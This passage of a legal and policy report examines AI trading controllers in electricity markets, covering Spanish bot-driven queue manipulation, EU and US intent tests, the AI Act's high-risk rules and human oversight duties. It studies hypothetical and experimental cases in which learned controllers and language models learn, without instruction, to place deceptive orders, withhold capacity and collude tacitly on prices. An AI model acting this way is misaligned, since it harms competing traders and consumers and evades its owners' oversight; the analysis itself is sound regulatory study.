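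ACER is also trying to automate its own work. At a workshop it held with the European Commission in June 2026, 73% of the 70 people who voted agreed that algorithmic trading requires more automated surveillance, including AI (ACER, 2026). ACER's report for the second quarter, announced in August, explains how it is adapting its surveillance to algorithms (ACER, 2026). National regulators still have to turn alerts into cases. ACER had 453 potential breaches under review at the end of March 2026, but it listed only eight published sanction decisions for the previous four quarters.

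### Spain's trading bots

The clearest European cases about algorithms come from Spain, where three companies used bots to get ahead in a queue. People appear to have chosen the tactic and used the bots to carry it out, and there is no published evidence that the bots had learned it themselves.

In late 2022, electricity was much more expensive in France than in Spain. New capacity to export power to France often became available at about 10 pm, and Spanish sellers competed to use it. The exchange, OMIE, ranked their orders by arrival time. Trading in the next day's contracts opened at 3.10 pm, so the company whose valid order arrived first that afternoon could be first to sell to France in the evening.

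CNMC's *Resolución del procedimiento sancionador incoado a Axpo Iberia S.L* (2024), the Spanish regulator's decision against one of the three, describes how Axpo submitted 20,480 offers to sell power for the next day between 30 September and 30 December 2022. The exchange rejected 89% of them, nearly all because they were below the minimum size. Axpo then cancelled 55.2% of the valid ones before anyone could accept them. The regulator thought Axpo meant to fulfil only the remaining 4.9% of its original offers. The others kept the exchange's queue busy, so competitors' orders had to wait.

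OMIE had tried to stop such behaviour in October by requiring a minimum time between messages from the same company. The bots sent messages anyway. In one five-minute period in December, OMIE received more than 20,000 messages, of which one was valid. On 20 December, it blocked Axpo's program.

Axpo argued that it had broken the minimum interval on only two days, and only in response to competitors who were doing the same. It also said that it had not affected the price and that nobody could have been misled, because other traders couldn't see its orders when they placed their own. The regulator replied that the orders gave a false picture of how much Axpo wanted to sell, and pointed to complaints from other traders about the uncertainty this caused.

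Axpo's argument about visibility has some force, since a signal normally has to reach someone to mislead them. But the offers reached the exchange's system and affected which company could sell first. An AI operator's orders can therefore be manipulative because of their effect on other companies' software, even if no human trader reads them.

ACER's *REMIT breaches* (2024) reports that Spain fined Axpo €1.5 million and Gesternova €6 million. According to MLex's *Neuro Energía y Gestión fined for market manipulation at Spain-France border* (2024), Neuro Energía was fined €1,081,502 and had coordinated the digital certificates of 34 other market participants. Axpo's fine was about 0.04% of its 2022 turnover of €3.49 billion. Under the revised law, the maximum fine for Axpo's conduct would have to be at least €524 million.

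In March 2023, the exchange began ranking these orders by price instead of arrival time, which removed the reason to race. An AI controller trained under the old rule would have had the same incentive to race as the three companies. Changing the rule was a more reliable fix than fining the companies whose bots the regulator could catch.

### Finland's erroneous bid

In November 2023, the energy trader Kinect Energy accidentally offered the Finnish market far more electricity for the next day than it could deliver. The day-ahead price fell to −€500/MWh, the lowest allowed, for several hours. In December 2025, Finland's energy regulator asked the country's Market Court to fine the company for market manipulation.

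| Company | What happened | Algorithm or error? | Outcome and status in ACER's report for early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuro Energía | Orders it did not mean to fulfil, using 34 participants' certificates | Bots | €1.08 million, open to appeal |
| Gesternova | Mass orders to get ahead in the queue | Bots | €6 million, open to appeal |
| Axpo Iberia | Mass orders to get ahead in the queue | Bots | €1.5 million, open to appeal |
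| Kinect Energy | One huge offer it could not deliver | Error | Proposed fine before the Market Court |

The Finnish case involves only one bad bid, but it matters for AI operators. If the court agrees with the regulator, a company can be guilty of market manipulation without intending it or using a sophisticated algorithm.

### Does manipulation require intent?

Under the EU's definition, an order is manipulative if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price. It is also manipulative if it fixes a price at an artificial level, unless the trader can show that they had a legitimate reason and that the order followed accepted market practice. ACER concludes that for orders and trades, "whether the behaviour is intentional or not is irrelevant". Intent matters only for *attempted* manipulation, where someone tries to distort the market and fails.

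ACER illustrates this with an algorithm that malfunctions. In the last minute of trading for one hour of electricity, it buys 39 MWh at €70/MWh, although the price would otherwise have closed at €40. The company overpays by €1,170 and also owes imbalance charges for energy it did not need. It reports the error to the exchange too late to cancel the trades. ACER classifies this as manipulation because the closing price no longer reflected real supply and demand.

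The guidance also makes companies responsible for a badly designed algorithm. In the EU, an owner therefore can't defend itself by saying the controller taught itself the tactic, because the regulator only needs to show what the orders did or were likely to do.

Under the American rule against market manipulation, liability depends partly on the trader's state of mind. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate wholesale electricity trading, adopted the rule in 2006. To prove a violation, FERC must show that the trader used fraud or deception in connection with a trade under FERC's authority, and did so intentionally or recklessly. American courts usually define recklessness as such an extreme departure from normal care that the trader either knew of the danger of misleading others or must have known, because it was so obvious.

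Intent can be easy to prove when a person designs the tactic. In 2015, an American jury convicted the futures trader Michael Coscia of spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them. His software followed fixed rules and was not AI. The programmer who wrote it testified that Coscia had asked for orders that would work as decoys, so prosecutors could use his instructions to prove his intent.

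With a learned controller, there may be no such instruction, because the developer only asked for profit. The two legal tests then give different answers:

| Situation | EU test for manipulation | US anti-manipulation rule |
|---|---|---|
| A person designs a bot to place deceptive orders | Breach | Breach |
| A malfunction sets an absurd price | Breach, on ACER's reading | No breach unless someone was reckless |
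| A controller learns to place deceptive orders and nobody notices | Breach if they mislead or are likely to | Depends on whether the danger was obvious |
| Staff notice the tactic and leave the controller running | Breach if it misleads or is likely to | Probably a knowing breach |
| The tactic fails, was unlikely to affect anyone, and no person intended it | Probably no breach | No breach |

The last row shows a small gap in both systems. For attempted manipulation, ACER suggests looking for intent in emails, trading plans or the algorithm's code, and says that an algorithm's designers can also be liable if its design reveals a manipulative purpose. This doesn't help much with a neural network whose developers gave it only the goal of making money.

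### Whose state of mind counts?

Under the American rule, an investigator would have to look for a person who knew or should have known that the controller would deceive other traders. The developer is an obvious candidate, but knowing that a controller seeks profit isn't the same as knowing that it will deceive. The case is stronger if the developer let it place and cancel thousands of orders in a simulator where cancelling was free and other traders reacted to its orders. Deceptive orders are then foreseeable, and not checking for them could be reckless.

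The owner's traders are easier to judge once the controller is running, because they see the cancelled orders and the profits. If a compliance officer asks about the pattern and a manager keeps the controller running because it earns well, the manager has adopted the tactic, no matter who or what invented it.

This test has the unwelcome effect of protecting companies that never examine their controller's behaviour, because it is harder to prove they knew about it. Liability for recklessness reduces this protection but does not remove it. Under the EU test, by contrast, a company can be liable whether or not it looked, so it benefits from finding the problem first.

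The EU test can seem harsh on a company that tested its controller carefully and was unlucky. The revised law partly addresses this by requiring regulators, when they set a fine, to consider the company's degree of responsibility, its gains, and what it did to prevent a repeat. A careful company may still be guilty of manipulation but should pay a smaller fine.

American law also has a rule that fits AI better than the one on manipulation, because FERC does not have to prove intent. The rule forbids companies that sell at market prices from giving market operators false or misleading information, but a company can defend itself by showing that it took proper care to prevent the error. If a controller regularly reported that an available battery was unavailable, an investigator could ask how the company tested and monitored the controller.

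REMIT's ban on manipulation also applies to anyone, not only the company that places the orders, so a vendor could still be liable even though Article 5a leaves it out. National law may also allow a regulator to pursue an individual who took part in the decision to trade. That test fits a human trader but is hard to apply to a bid that no one approved. An engineer who chose the objective function years earlier could reasonably deny having taken part in the decision.

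### Was keeping the 80 MWh manipulation?

On the facts so far, the battery's owner probably did not manipulate the market, because nothing suggests the controller planned from the start not to deliver the 80 MWh. Keeping the energy may have broken the owner's duty to strive for balance, but changing the plan, even unwisely or selfishly, does not necessarily send a false signal.

When a company withholds generating capacity, ACER says the regulator should ask whether the company could influence the price and whether it had a legitimate technical, regulatory or economic reason. One such reason is *opportunity cost*, the value of using the same energy at another time. ACER gives the example of a hydropower reservoir, and a battery's owner faces the same choice. The comparison is imperfect because the battery had already sold the energy it withheld, but the owner would have a reasonable defence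 if its forecasts showed a higher price later.

A pattern of missed deliveries would be harder to defend. Suppose the controller sold energy every evening and often failed to deliver it, because it had learned that the imbalance price was usually lower than its sale price. Under ACER's guidance, sell orders larger than the company's real interest in selling may be false signals. The controller's orders would suggest a supply of electricity that it had little intention of providing, although a learned policy may not have intentions in the usual sense.

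The case becomes worse for the owner if it also has a gas plant. Suppose the plant sells 300 MWh in the balancing market that evening, and the missing 80 MWh raises the price there, along with the imbalance price, from €400 to €600/MWh:

- battery delivers: €7,200 + 300 × €400 = €127,200
- battery keeps its energy: −€40,800 + 300 × €600 = €139,200

The battery loses money, but the company gains €12,000 overall and still has 80 MWh to sell. A controller that maximises the whole company's income could learn this tactic without anyone describing it. It would have to train in a simulator where its actions change prices, unlike the one used for the Houston controllers.

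The EU regulator would not need to prove that anyone planned this. It would have a strong argument that the price was artificial, and the owner would have to show a legitimate reason for the missing energy. If the owner said the energy was being held for a better price later, rerunning the controller on the same data without the gas plant's income in its objective could test that explanation. If the controller then delivered the 80 MWh, the hope of a better price was not the real reason.

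FERC would have a harder case on the same facts because it would need to show deception, and that someone at the company knew about the strategy or recklessly ignored an obvious risk. Whoever put the battery and the gas plant into one objective function might have foreseen the strategy, but combining assets is normal in energy trading and often lowers costs. Once a profit report showed that the battery's losses regularly coincided with the gas plant's best hours, the company could less easily claim that it didn't know.

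### Can controllers learn to keep prices high together?

Manipulation by one company is easier to recognise than *tacit collusion*, in which several sellers avoid competing without an agreement. Each seller's controller keeps its price high because it has learned that undercutting the others leads to a price war.

The best-known experiment did not involve electricity. Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), let simple learning programs set prices for competing products in a simulated market. The programs could see past prices but could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. The researchers measured the result as:

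profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A value of 0 means full competition, and 1 means that the sellers earn as much as a monopolist would. The programs typically reached 0.7 to 0.9. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and both then gradually returned to the high level. This suggests that they had learned to punish price cuts, as members of a human cartel might, and had not just failed to find the competitive price.

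In *Agent-Based Analysis of Capacity Withholding and Tacit Collusion in Electricity Markets* (2007), Tellidou and Bakirtzis had reported related behaviour in a simulated market. Generators bid in repeated hourly auctions on a two-location network, where limited transmission could make prices differ between the locations. Each generator chose its bids using a version of the same learning method. The researchers observed generators withholding capacity and colluding tacitly, both when there were two of them and when there were eight.

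Language models may need much less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had models set prices against each other in a simulated consumer market. The models weren't told to collude, but they reached prices above the competitive level within runs of 300 rounds. Prices were lower when the prompt included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. An owner could therefore use a harmless-looking sentence to influence how hard its agent competes.

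There are good reasons to doubt that real power markets would behave like this:

- **Time.** The simple programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds. At one decision every quarter of an hour, 500,000 rounds would take more than 14 years.
- **Similar competitors.** In most experiments, all sellers use the same kind of algorithm and face stable demand. A real market has many kinds of bidder, changing weather and power plants that break down.
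- **Algorithm design.** Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (2022), found that programs priced much more competitively if they also learned from what other prices would have earned, instead of only from the price they had tried.

The objection about time is the weakest of these. A vendor can run 500,000 rounds in a simulator before the controller places its first real bid, and one run with language models took only 300 rounds, or just over three days of quarter-hour bidding. The objection about similar competitors is convincing for a large exchange with thousands of traders. It is less convincing for a local reserve market like Queensland's during a line outage, where a few batteries may be the only cheap suppliers and may share a vendor.

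German petrol stations, which can change their prices many times a day, provide evidence from outside the laboratory. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, 2024) uses changes in pricing patterns to estimate when stations adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed locally, their margins rose only if both had adopted it. The researchers could not inspect the software or show how it had learned, but the finding is hard to explain if the software only helped each station manage its own costs.

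### When there is no agreement to punish

EU competition law prohibits companies from restricting competition through agreements or concerted practices, and from abusing a dominant position. Companies are generally free to observe competitors' prices and adapt to them. If two owners who never communicate buy different controllers, and the controllers learn to keep prices high, there may be no agreement for a competition authority to find. Neither owner is likely to be dominant on its own.

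Battery owners that share a software vendor might be accused of collusion if they knew that the software coordinated their bids. Using the same product without knowing this would not be enough. The EU's Court of Justice applied similar reasoning in *Eturas* (2016), which concerned a Lithuanian booking platform that had limited the discounts travel agencies could offer. The court held that agencies which knew about the limit and did not object could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice.

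REMIT reaches further because it doesn't require an agreement or a dominant position. ACER includes companies that withhold capacity while "acting independently or in collaboration". If learned controllers keep batteries out of the market when selling would be profitable, the regulator can ask each owner for a legitimate reason, even if the owners have never heard of each other.

Each owner could make a good case for waiting to sell by showing that its controller expected a higher price later and that its forecasts were usually right. But the later price may be high only because the other controllers are also waiting. The opportunity cost is real for each owner, even though the controllers together have created it. A regulator that examines one battery at a time could therefore accept every owner's explanation even though competition would not have produced the resulting price.

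## When does the law require human oversight and records?

A regulator can check a battery owner's explanation only if the owner kept records and someone at the company understood what the controller was doing. The EU's AI Act requires records and human oversight, but only for AI systems it classes as *high-risk*. A controller that only trades a battery's energy probably falls outside that class, even though its decisions can cost other people a lot of money.

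The Act became law in 2024, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended it in July 2026. An energy company has to answer four questions to find out whether its software is high-risk:

1. Is it an AI system?
2. Is it meant for running critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply?
3. Is it a safety component?
4. Does an exception apply?

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out the Commission's view of which AI systems are high-risk, with examples from the energy sector. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but companies and national regulators are likely to use them as a starting point.

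### Is it an AI system?

The Act covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. A controller of this kind counts whether or not it keeps learning after deployment. A fixed rule that charges a battery when the price falls below €20/MWh does not count, because the Act's recitals exclude programs that only follow rules written by people.

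Mathematical optimisation is harder to classify. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of AI exclude some long-established optimisation methods, yet the 2026 amendment includes systems "based on search and optimisation" in a list of AI technologies. That list only sorts AI systems for the bodies that assess them, so it does not settle whether a plain battery optimiser is AI. The answer affects few commercial products. If machine learning supplies the price forecasts, as in Fluence's Mosaic, at least that part is AI. The draft also treats linked AI components with a common purpose as a single system, so a vendor can't avoid the Act by selling the forecaster and the bidder as separate modules.

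Classifying a system as AI has few legal consequences by itself. The Florence School of Regulation cites the Commission's statement that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act.

### Is it used to run critical infrastructure?

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the management and operation of electricity, gas and heating supply. For electricity, the draft covers generation, networks, power exchanges, storage, demand response and *aggregation*, which means controlling many small units as if they were one. It excludes safety components in nuclear energy production, because separate EU laws and treaties apply to them.

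The European Commission adds that an AI system is high-risk only if its user is a *critical entity*, a company that a member state has designated under the EU's 2022 directive on the resilience of essential services. Governments had until 17 July 2026 to make these designations, which depend on how badly an incident at the company would disrupt the service. This condition excludes many companies, and the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) points out that the same AI system is not high-risk if one of them uses it.

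This condition is open to challenge. The AI Act borrows the directive's definition of critical infrastructure, which covers any facility or system necessary for an essential service and doesn't mention designation. A court could decide that the Commission has confused critical infrastructure with companies designated as critical.

The difference matters most for vendors with many small customers. Suppose one vendor's controller runs fifty 100 MW batteries, each with a different owner. A faulty update could switch off 5,000 MW at once, more than the sudden loss of 3,000 MW for which continental Europe sizes its fastest reserves. The draft would not class the controller as high-risk if no government has designated any of the owners, or the vendor as an aggregator. Governments designate companies individually, but the danger here comes from software that the companies share.

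The vendor may not know which of its customers have been designated as critical entities, since they do not have to reveal that status. The Commission suggests that the customer can ask in its contract for a system that meets the high-risk requirements.

### Is it a safety component?

Since 27 July 2026, the Act has had a new definition of a safety component. A component qualifies in either of two ways:

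- **Purpose.** The provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property.
- **Failure.** Its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property, whatever the provider intended.

The amendment also added three paragraphs to Article 6, on classification, two of which matter for AI operators. Under Article 6(1a), an AI system is not a safety component if its users employ it only for non-safety aspects of certain functions, including performance optimisation, service efficiency and automation. Article 6(1b) overrides this exclusion for AI systems "the failure or malfunctioning of which would endanger health and safety".

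An AI operator that makes economic decisions usually optimises performance, so Article 6(1a) seems to exclude it, but Article 6(1b) still covers it if a malfunction would put people in danger. A company therefore has to study how its trading software could fail before it can conclude that the exclusion applies.

Articles 6(1a) and 6(1b) leave unclear whether a system that endangers only property is covered. The definition includes danger to property, but Article 6(1b) refers only to health and safety. Suppose an optimiser's failure could burn out a transformer in an empty, fenced substation. The optimiser meets the definition, but Article 6(1a) may exclude it because it is an optimiser, and Article 6(1b) may not bring it back into scope. The regulation's recitals refer to the safety of "persons or property" together, which supports covering property but doesn't settle the question.

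The Commission published its draft two months before the amendment became law, and its approach to infrastructure is narrower. An AI system must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, by performing at least one of six functions:

- detecting dangerous situations
- detecting urgent maintenance needs
- preventing harm
- limiting harm
- reducing the consequences of harm
- supervising another safety system.

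All six are protective. Software that protects nothing but could cause an accident if it failed does not clearly fit any of them.

For ordinary products, however, the same draft treats dangerous failure as enough to classify an AI system as high-risk. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's New Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) lists examples from the draft, including lift doors and software that optimises household appliances, where a malfunction could injure someone. It is hard to see why the law should be more cautious about a lift than about a power grid, and the Commission will need to explain in the final guidelines how its narrow approach fits with Article 6(1b).

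Economic harm doesn't count in any of these versions. The European Commission says that a component designed solely to prevent non-physical harm is not a safety component. So a program that caps a battery's trading losses or stops the battery from pushing up the market price has no safety function in this sense.

### The Commission's electricity examples

The draft lists two electricity systems as high-risk and seven as not high-risk. None of the nine dispatches power plants or submits bids, so the Commission has not yet given an example of an AI system that operates the electricity supply.

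The closest example to the battery case is a system that forecasts grid imbalances under a person's supervision. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could mislead market players, lead to poor dispatch decisions, affect grid stability and disrupt electricity supply. It still doesn't class the system as high-risk, because it sees no direct link between the system and the potential harm. By this reasoning, an AI system can contribute to a blackout without being high-risk, as long as other companies' decisions come between the system and the blackout.

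A system that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as load distribution, stability or shutdown. It is not high-risk if its output helps to improve operations later, or if it only warns the control room of a likely outage as one precaution among several. The classification depends on how much the control room relies on the result, so two systems running the same model on the same data could be classified differently.

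The Commission's reasons for these distinctions are not always consistent. It argues that the warning system is harmless because a false alarm does not cause an outage. But when people rely on the system, a missed alarm can contribute to one, as happened at FirstEnergy in August 2003.

The draft also excludes one anomaly detector partly because a human operator checks its output, although it states elsewhere that human involvement does not affect whether a listed use is high-risk. It also draws opposite conclusions from the fact that a road system can function without the AI. It gives this as a reason not to class a traffic-analysis tool as high-risk, but also as partial evidence that a system that detects heavy loads on weak bridges is an additional safety component, like an emergency button.

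In one pair of traffic examples, an AI system that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, while one that analyses traffic flow without directly triggering changes is not. An AI system that opens and closes power lines is more like the one that adjusts traffic lights, which suggests that it may also be high-risk.

### Does an exception apply?

Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use can still fall outside the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk. The exception covers narrow procedural tasks, improvements to completed human work, checks for departures from earlier human decisions, and preparatory tasks. A provider that relies on the exception must document its assessment and register the system.

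The exception is unlikely to help in energy. McCann FitzGerald argues that a system that directly protects infrastructure is by definition doing more than a minor supporting task. An AI operator also carries out decisions itself instead of preparing them for a person, which makes the exception harder to claim. According to the European Commission, a provider cannot turn a high-risk system into a low-risk one simply by requiring human involvement.

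### How the battery controller would fare

The controller that kept its 80 MWh is an AI system, and storage is part of the electricity supply. Its owner may or may not be a critical entity. Even if the owner is one, the controller's purpose is to earn money, so the legal requirement for human oversight and records depends on whether a malfunction would endanger anyone.

In the example, the missing energy leaves the grid short of power, and the grid operator disconnects a factory in a controlled way. Several safeguards stand between the controller and an injury, including the grid's reserves and the grid operator's own plan for disconnecting customers. The draft counts such backups against high-risk status. A provider would therefore have good grounds to conclude that the controller is not a safety component, but the answer changes with the job it does:

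| AI system, used by a critical entity | Probably high-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of electricity demand | No | Other systems handle safety |
| Controller that only trades a battery's energy | No | It optimises income, and other safeguards limit the danger |
| The same controller, able to override the battery's temperature limits | Yes | A malfunction could start a fire |
| Controller that guarantees emergency power for a hospital | Yes | Its purpose is to prevent harm, and its failure could cost lives |
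| Grid operator's AI that switches lines or disconnects customers | Yes | A malfunction could directly cause dangerous outages |

Only the demand forecast comes directly from the draft. The other rows are based on its reasoning and the amended Act. As the third row shows, an owner can keep a trading controller out of the high-risk class by having an independent protection system enforce temperature limits that the AI cannot change. This also makes a bad trading decision less likely to cause a fire.

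An AI system in an industrial plant is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product that the law requires an independent body to assess. If a learned controller like the one at Fadhili ran a gas plant in the EU, it might be a safety component of pressure equipment or of equipment for explosive atmospheres.

A company whose controller is not high-risk has very few duties under the AI Act. It must take steps to help its staff understand AI, but since the 2026 amendment it need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Its duties to test, monitor and document a trading algorithm come from the EU's market rules instead.

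### When the rules start to apply

High-risk systems in critical infrastructure must meet the requirements from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than the original Act provided. Safety components of regulated products have until 2 August 2028. Articles 6(1a) and 6(1b) follow the same two dates because they belong to the chapter on high-risk systems. The new definition of a safety component is already in force, but it has little practical effect until those duties begin.

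The EU delayed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. A provider that follows an official European standard can presume it complies with the corresponding part of the Act. The implementation timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The others were still in development, after the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

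The guidelines on classification are also unfinished. The European Commission's consultation closed on 23 July 2026, and the Florence School of Regulation expected the final version by the end of the year. The Commission's help page for companies, *Critical Infrastructure*, refers readers to the draft and repeats its examples.

The Act applies to systems already in use before the start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The European Union extended this exemption to every unit of the same type and model, so a vendor that puts one controller into service in November 2027 can keep selling identical ones for years without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

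It is unclear how this exemption applies to an adaptive controller. A controller that retrains itself every night may behave very differently in 2029 than it did in 2027, even though nobody has redesigned it. A vendor will argue that retraining is part of the original design. That is reasonable if the controller learns from new prices under the same limits, but not if it has acquired a new objective function or control over new equipment.

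### What provider and deployer must do

For a high-risk system, the Act divides duties between the *provider*, which develops the system and puts it on the market or into service, and the *deployer*, which uses it under its own authority. In the battery case, these would usually be the vendor and the asset owner. A vendor that also runs the controller as a service could be both.

| Duty | Provider | Deployer |
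|---|---|---|
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Assign people with the competence, training, authority and support to do this |
| Logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Build in automatic logging, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Serious incidents (Articles 26 and 73) | Report to the national authority, normally within 15 days | Tell the provider immediately, then the authority |
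| Changes (Articles 25 and 43) | Assess the system again after a substantial modification | Take over the provider's duties if it makes such a modification itself |

Article 14 requires **oversight** by people who can follow what the system is doing, notice when it behaves abnormally and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its decisions and stop it safely. The oversight measures have to suit the system's risks and degree of autonomy. They don't have to include approval of each decision, so a grid controller may act every few seconds if someone can intervene. The provider also has to make overseers aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. The next section covers whether a person can do all this at the speed of a power market.

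Switching off a battery controller halfway through a delivery can make a power shortage worse. To make the stop safe, the provider has to decide in advance what the battery does after someone presses the stop button.

Article 26 focuses more on the deployer's organisation. Even a well-trained overseer doesn't satisfy it without authority. If a shift engineer needs a trading manager's permission to override a profitable controller, the company probably hasn't given the engineer the authority the Act requires.

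Logs under Article 12 must help people to identify dangerous situations, detect substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. They do not have to explain economic choices, so a log could comply and still omit the price forecast that made the controller hold back its energy. The minimum storage period is six months, but an injured person normally has three years to bring a claim under the new product liability rules. The deployer may have lawfully deleted the logs before the claim is brought. Other laws can require longer storage, and a careful company would keep the logs longer anyway.

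**Incidents** require a report only if they meet the Act's definition of serious. Serious incidents include death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, and "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. The provider must report such a disruption within two days and a death within ten.

The factory's €440,000 in lost production is none of these things. Its spoiled batch, worth €60,000, is property damage, but a regulator might not consider it serious enough. Even a national blackout is arguably not an irreversible disruption if the power is back by the next morning, although it may have cost billions. A provider would be unwise to rely on that argument, since a large blackout is likely to harm someone's health, but the wording shows again that the Act is not aimed at economic loss.

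The rules on **changes** matter most for adaptive systems. A provider must assess whether a high-risk system meets the requirements before putting it on the market, and again after a substantial modification. Repeating the assessment after every nightly update would make continuous learning practically impossible, so Article 43 exempts changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment.

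The provider of a grid controller might, for example, document that the controller retrains every night on the latest 90 days of data, that its operating envelope never changes, and that each new version must pass a test on ten past shortages before it takes over. An update within this plan would not need a new assessment, but an update that skipped the test or changed the controller's objective would fall outside the plan and might well need one. The people who write the plan decide how far the controller may change, so they will bear more responsibility than the engineers on duty when an update goes wrong.

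Article 15 also requires a system that keeps learning to be built to reduce the risk of *feedback loops*, in which biased outputs affect the data it later learns from. A system that controls batteries is in a feedback loop if it flattens the evening price and then trains on the flatter price, though it is debatable whether its outputs are biased in the Act's sense.

### How much of this anyone outside can check

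For critical infrastructure, the provider carries out the assessment itself and doesn't need an independent body's approval. National authorities can inspect the result afterwards. The 2026 amendment generally puts the EU's AI Office in charge when a system runs on a general-purpose AI model from the same provider, but national authorities remain in charge of critical infrastructure systems. Fines for breaking the main duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

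The public has less access to information about these systems than about other high-risk AI. Someone harmed by an AI system's rejection of their loan application can, under certain conditions, demand an explanation of the system's role in the decision. The Act excludes critical infrastructure from this right and from the fundamental rights impact assessments that some deployers must carry out. Providers also register these systems with national authorities instead of in the public part of the EU's database. Secrecy makes sense as protection against sabotage, but the disconnected factory has no right under the Act to ask what the controller did.

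An owner can also acquire the provider's duties without intending to. Suppose an owner that is a critical entity buys a trading controller and later reprograms it to guarantee emergency power for a hospital. The new purpose makes the system high-risk, so the owner becomes its provider. Under the 2026 amendment, the original vendor must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system can fail, and provide access for testing.

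The vendor can avoid this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its product into a high-risk system. Vendors have good reason to put this in their contracts, and owners should check for it before changing what a controller does. According to the European Commission, however, a clause that excludes high-risk uses is not enough if the vendor's marketing promotes them.

### Rules outside the AI Act

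Elsewhere, energy regulators and lawmakers have mostly either built on older control-room rules or issued voluntary guidance. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for the continent's large grids. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advises owners of American infrastructure, and Ofgem regulates energy markets in Great Britain.

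| Rule | Binding? | On whom? | Does it cover economic decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear operator licensing | Yes | Reactor owners and their control-room staff | Only if they change the reactor's output |
| NERC operator certification | Yes | Grid operators | Only if they also affect reliability |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Yes | Deployers of AI that controls critical infrastructure | Not specifically |
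| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Yes | Companies that develop AI or offer products and services based on it | Only if they affect life, safety or basic rights |
| Guidance from CISA and partners | No | Owners and operators of critical infrastructure | Hardly, as it is about safety and security |
| Ofgem's guidance on AI | No | Energy companies and their AI suppliers | Yes, in general terms |

American nuclear law comes closest to requiring a person's approval for each action. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules, only licensed operators and supervised trainees may manipulate a reactor's controls. Anyone who uses other equipment that can affect the reactor's power needs the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls. An AI system could therefore calculate how much to reduce a reactor's output when the electricity price turns negative, but a licensed operator would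 have to agree to the reduction. The licence is issued to an individual, so the commission can suspend or revoke it if that person breaks the rules.

This would be hard to copy for batteries. Reactors rarely change their output, while a battery in Australia's market can submit a new bid every five minutes, or 288 times a day. A person who had to approve every bid would soon be approving them without thinking.

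NERC's standard for operating staff, PER-003, requires grid operators to fill the real-time positions that affect reliability with people who hold a valid NERC certificate. Software can't hold one, so a grid operator could not leave its control room to an AI system. But the standard does not require certified staff to approve each command. Grid operators have long used automatic programs that adjust power plants every few seconds, and an AI system could do more of this work as long as certified people stayed on duty and in charge.

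The company that owns a battery does not need a NERC certificate, and neither do its traders or the vendor that writes their software. The owner of a large battery must generally follow a grid operator's instructions, unless that would be unsafe, physically impossible or illegal. A certified person can therefore order the battery to deliver power, but only after noticing that it has not done so.

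Montana's 2025 law mainly limits the government's power to restrict private computing, but it is unusual in also dealing directly with AI control of infrastructure. If AI controls a critical facility wholly or in part, the deployer must write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The deployer has to develop this policy after deploying the system, which may be too late to inform the decision to give AI control.

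South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. It classes AI systems as *high-impact* if they can significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights in certain fields, including energy supply. Unlike in the EU, this classification does not depend on whether the system is a safety component. A company that offers high-impact AI must manage its risks, arrange human supervision, explain results as far as is technically possible, and keep documents that show what it did.

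These duties fall on companies that develop AI or use it to offer products and services. An asset owner that only uses a vendor's controller for its own battery might count as a user, in which case the vendor would carry most of the responsibility. Fines are capped at 30 million won (about US$20,000), and the government has promised not to impose any for at least the first year.

The two sets of guidance are more specific about daily practice. In December 2025, CISA and partner agencies from countries including Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom published principles for using AI in *operational technology*, the systems that control physical equipment. The agencies advise companies to keep people responsible for safety, to test AI before connecting it to equipment, and to have a way of running the plant without it. They also warn against letting language models make safety decisions.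 Following this advice would make an owner's battery safer, but it wouldn't clarify who should be accountable for a bad trade.

Ofgem's guidance of May 2025 covers the use of AI across the energy sector and applies to more business decisions. It asks companies to match their governance and human oversight to the risk, including risks to fair treatment of consumers. A company's board remains accountable even if a supplier provides the AI. The guidance creates no new obligations, so Ofgem cannot punish a company merely for ignoring it. But licence conditions still apply when AI makes the decision, and a company that has broken one would find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care if it had ignored the guidance.

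## Can a person supervise decisions made this fast?

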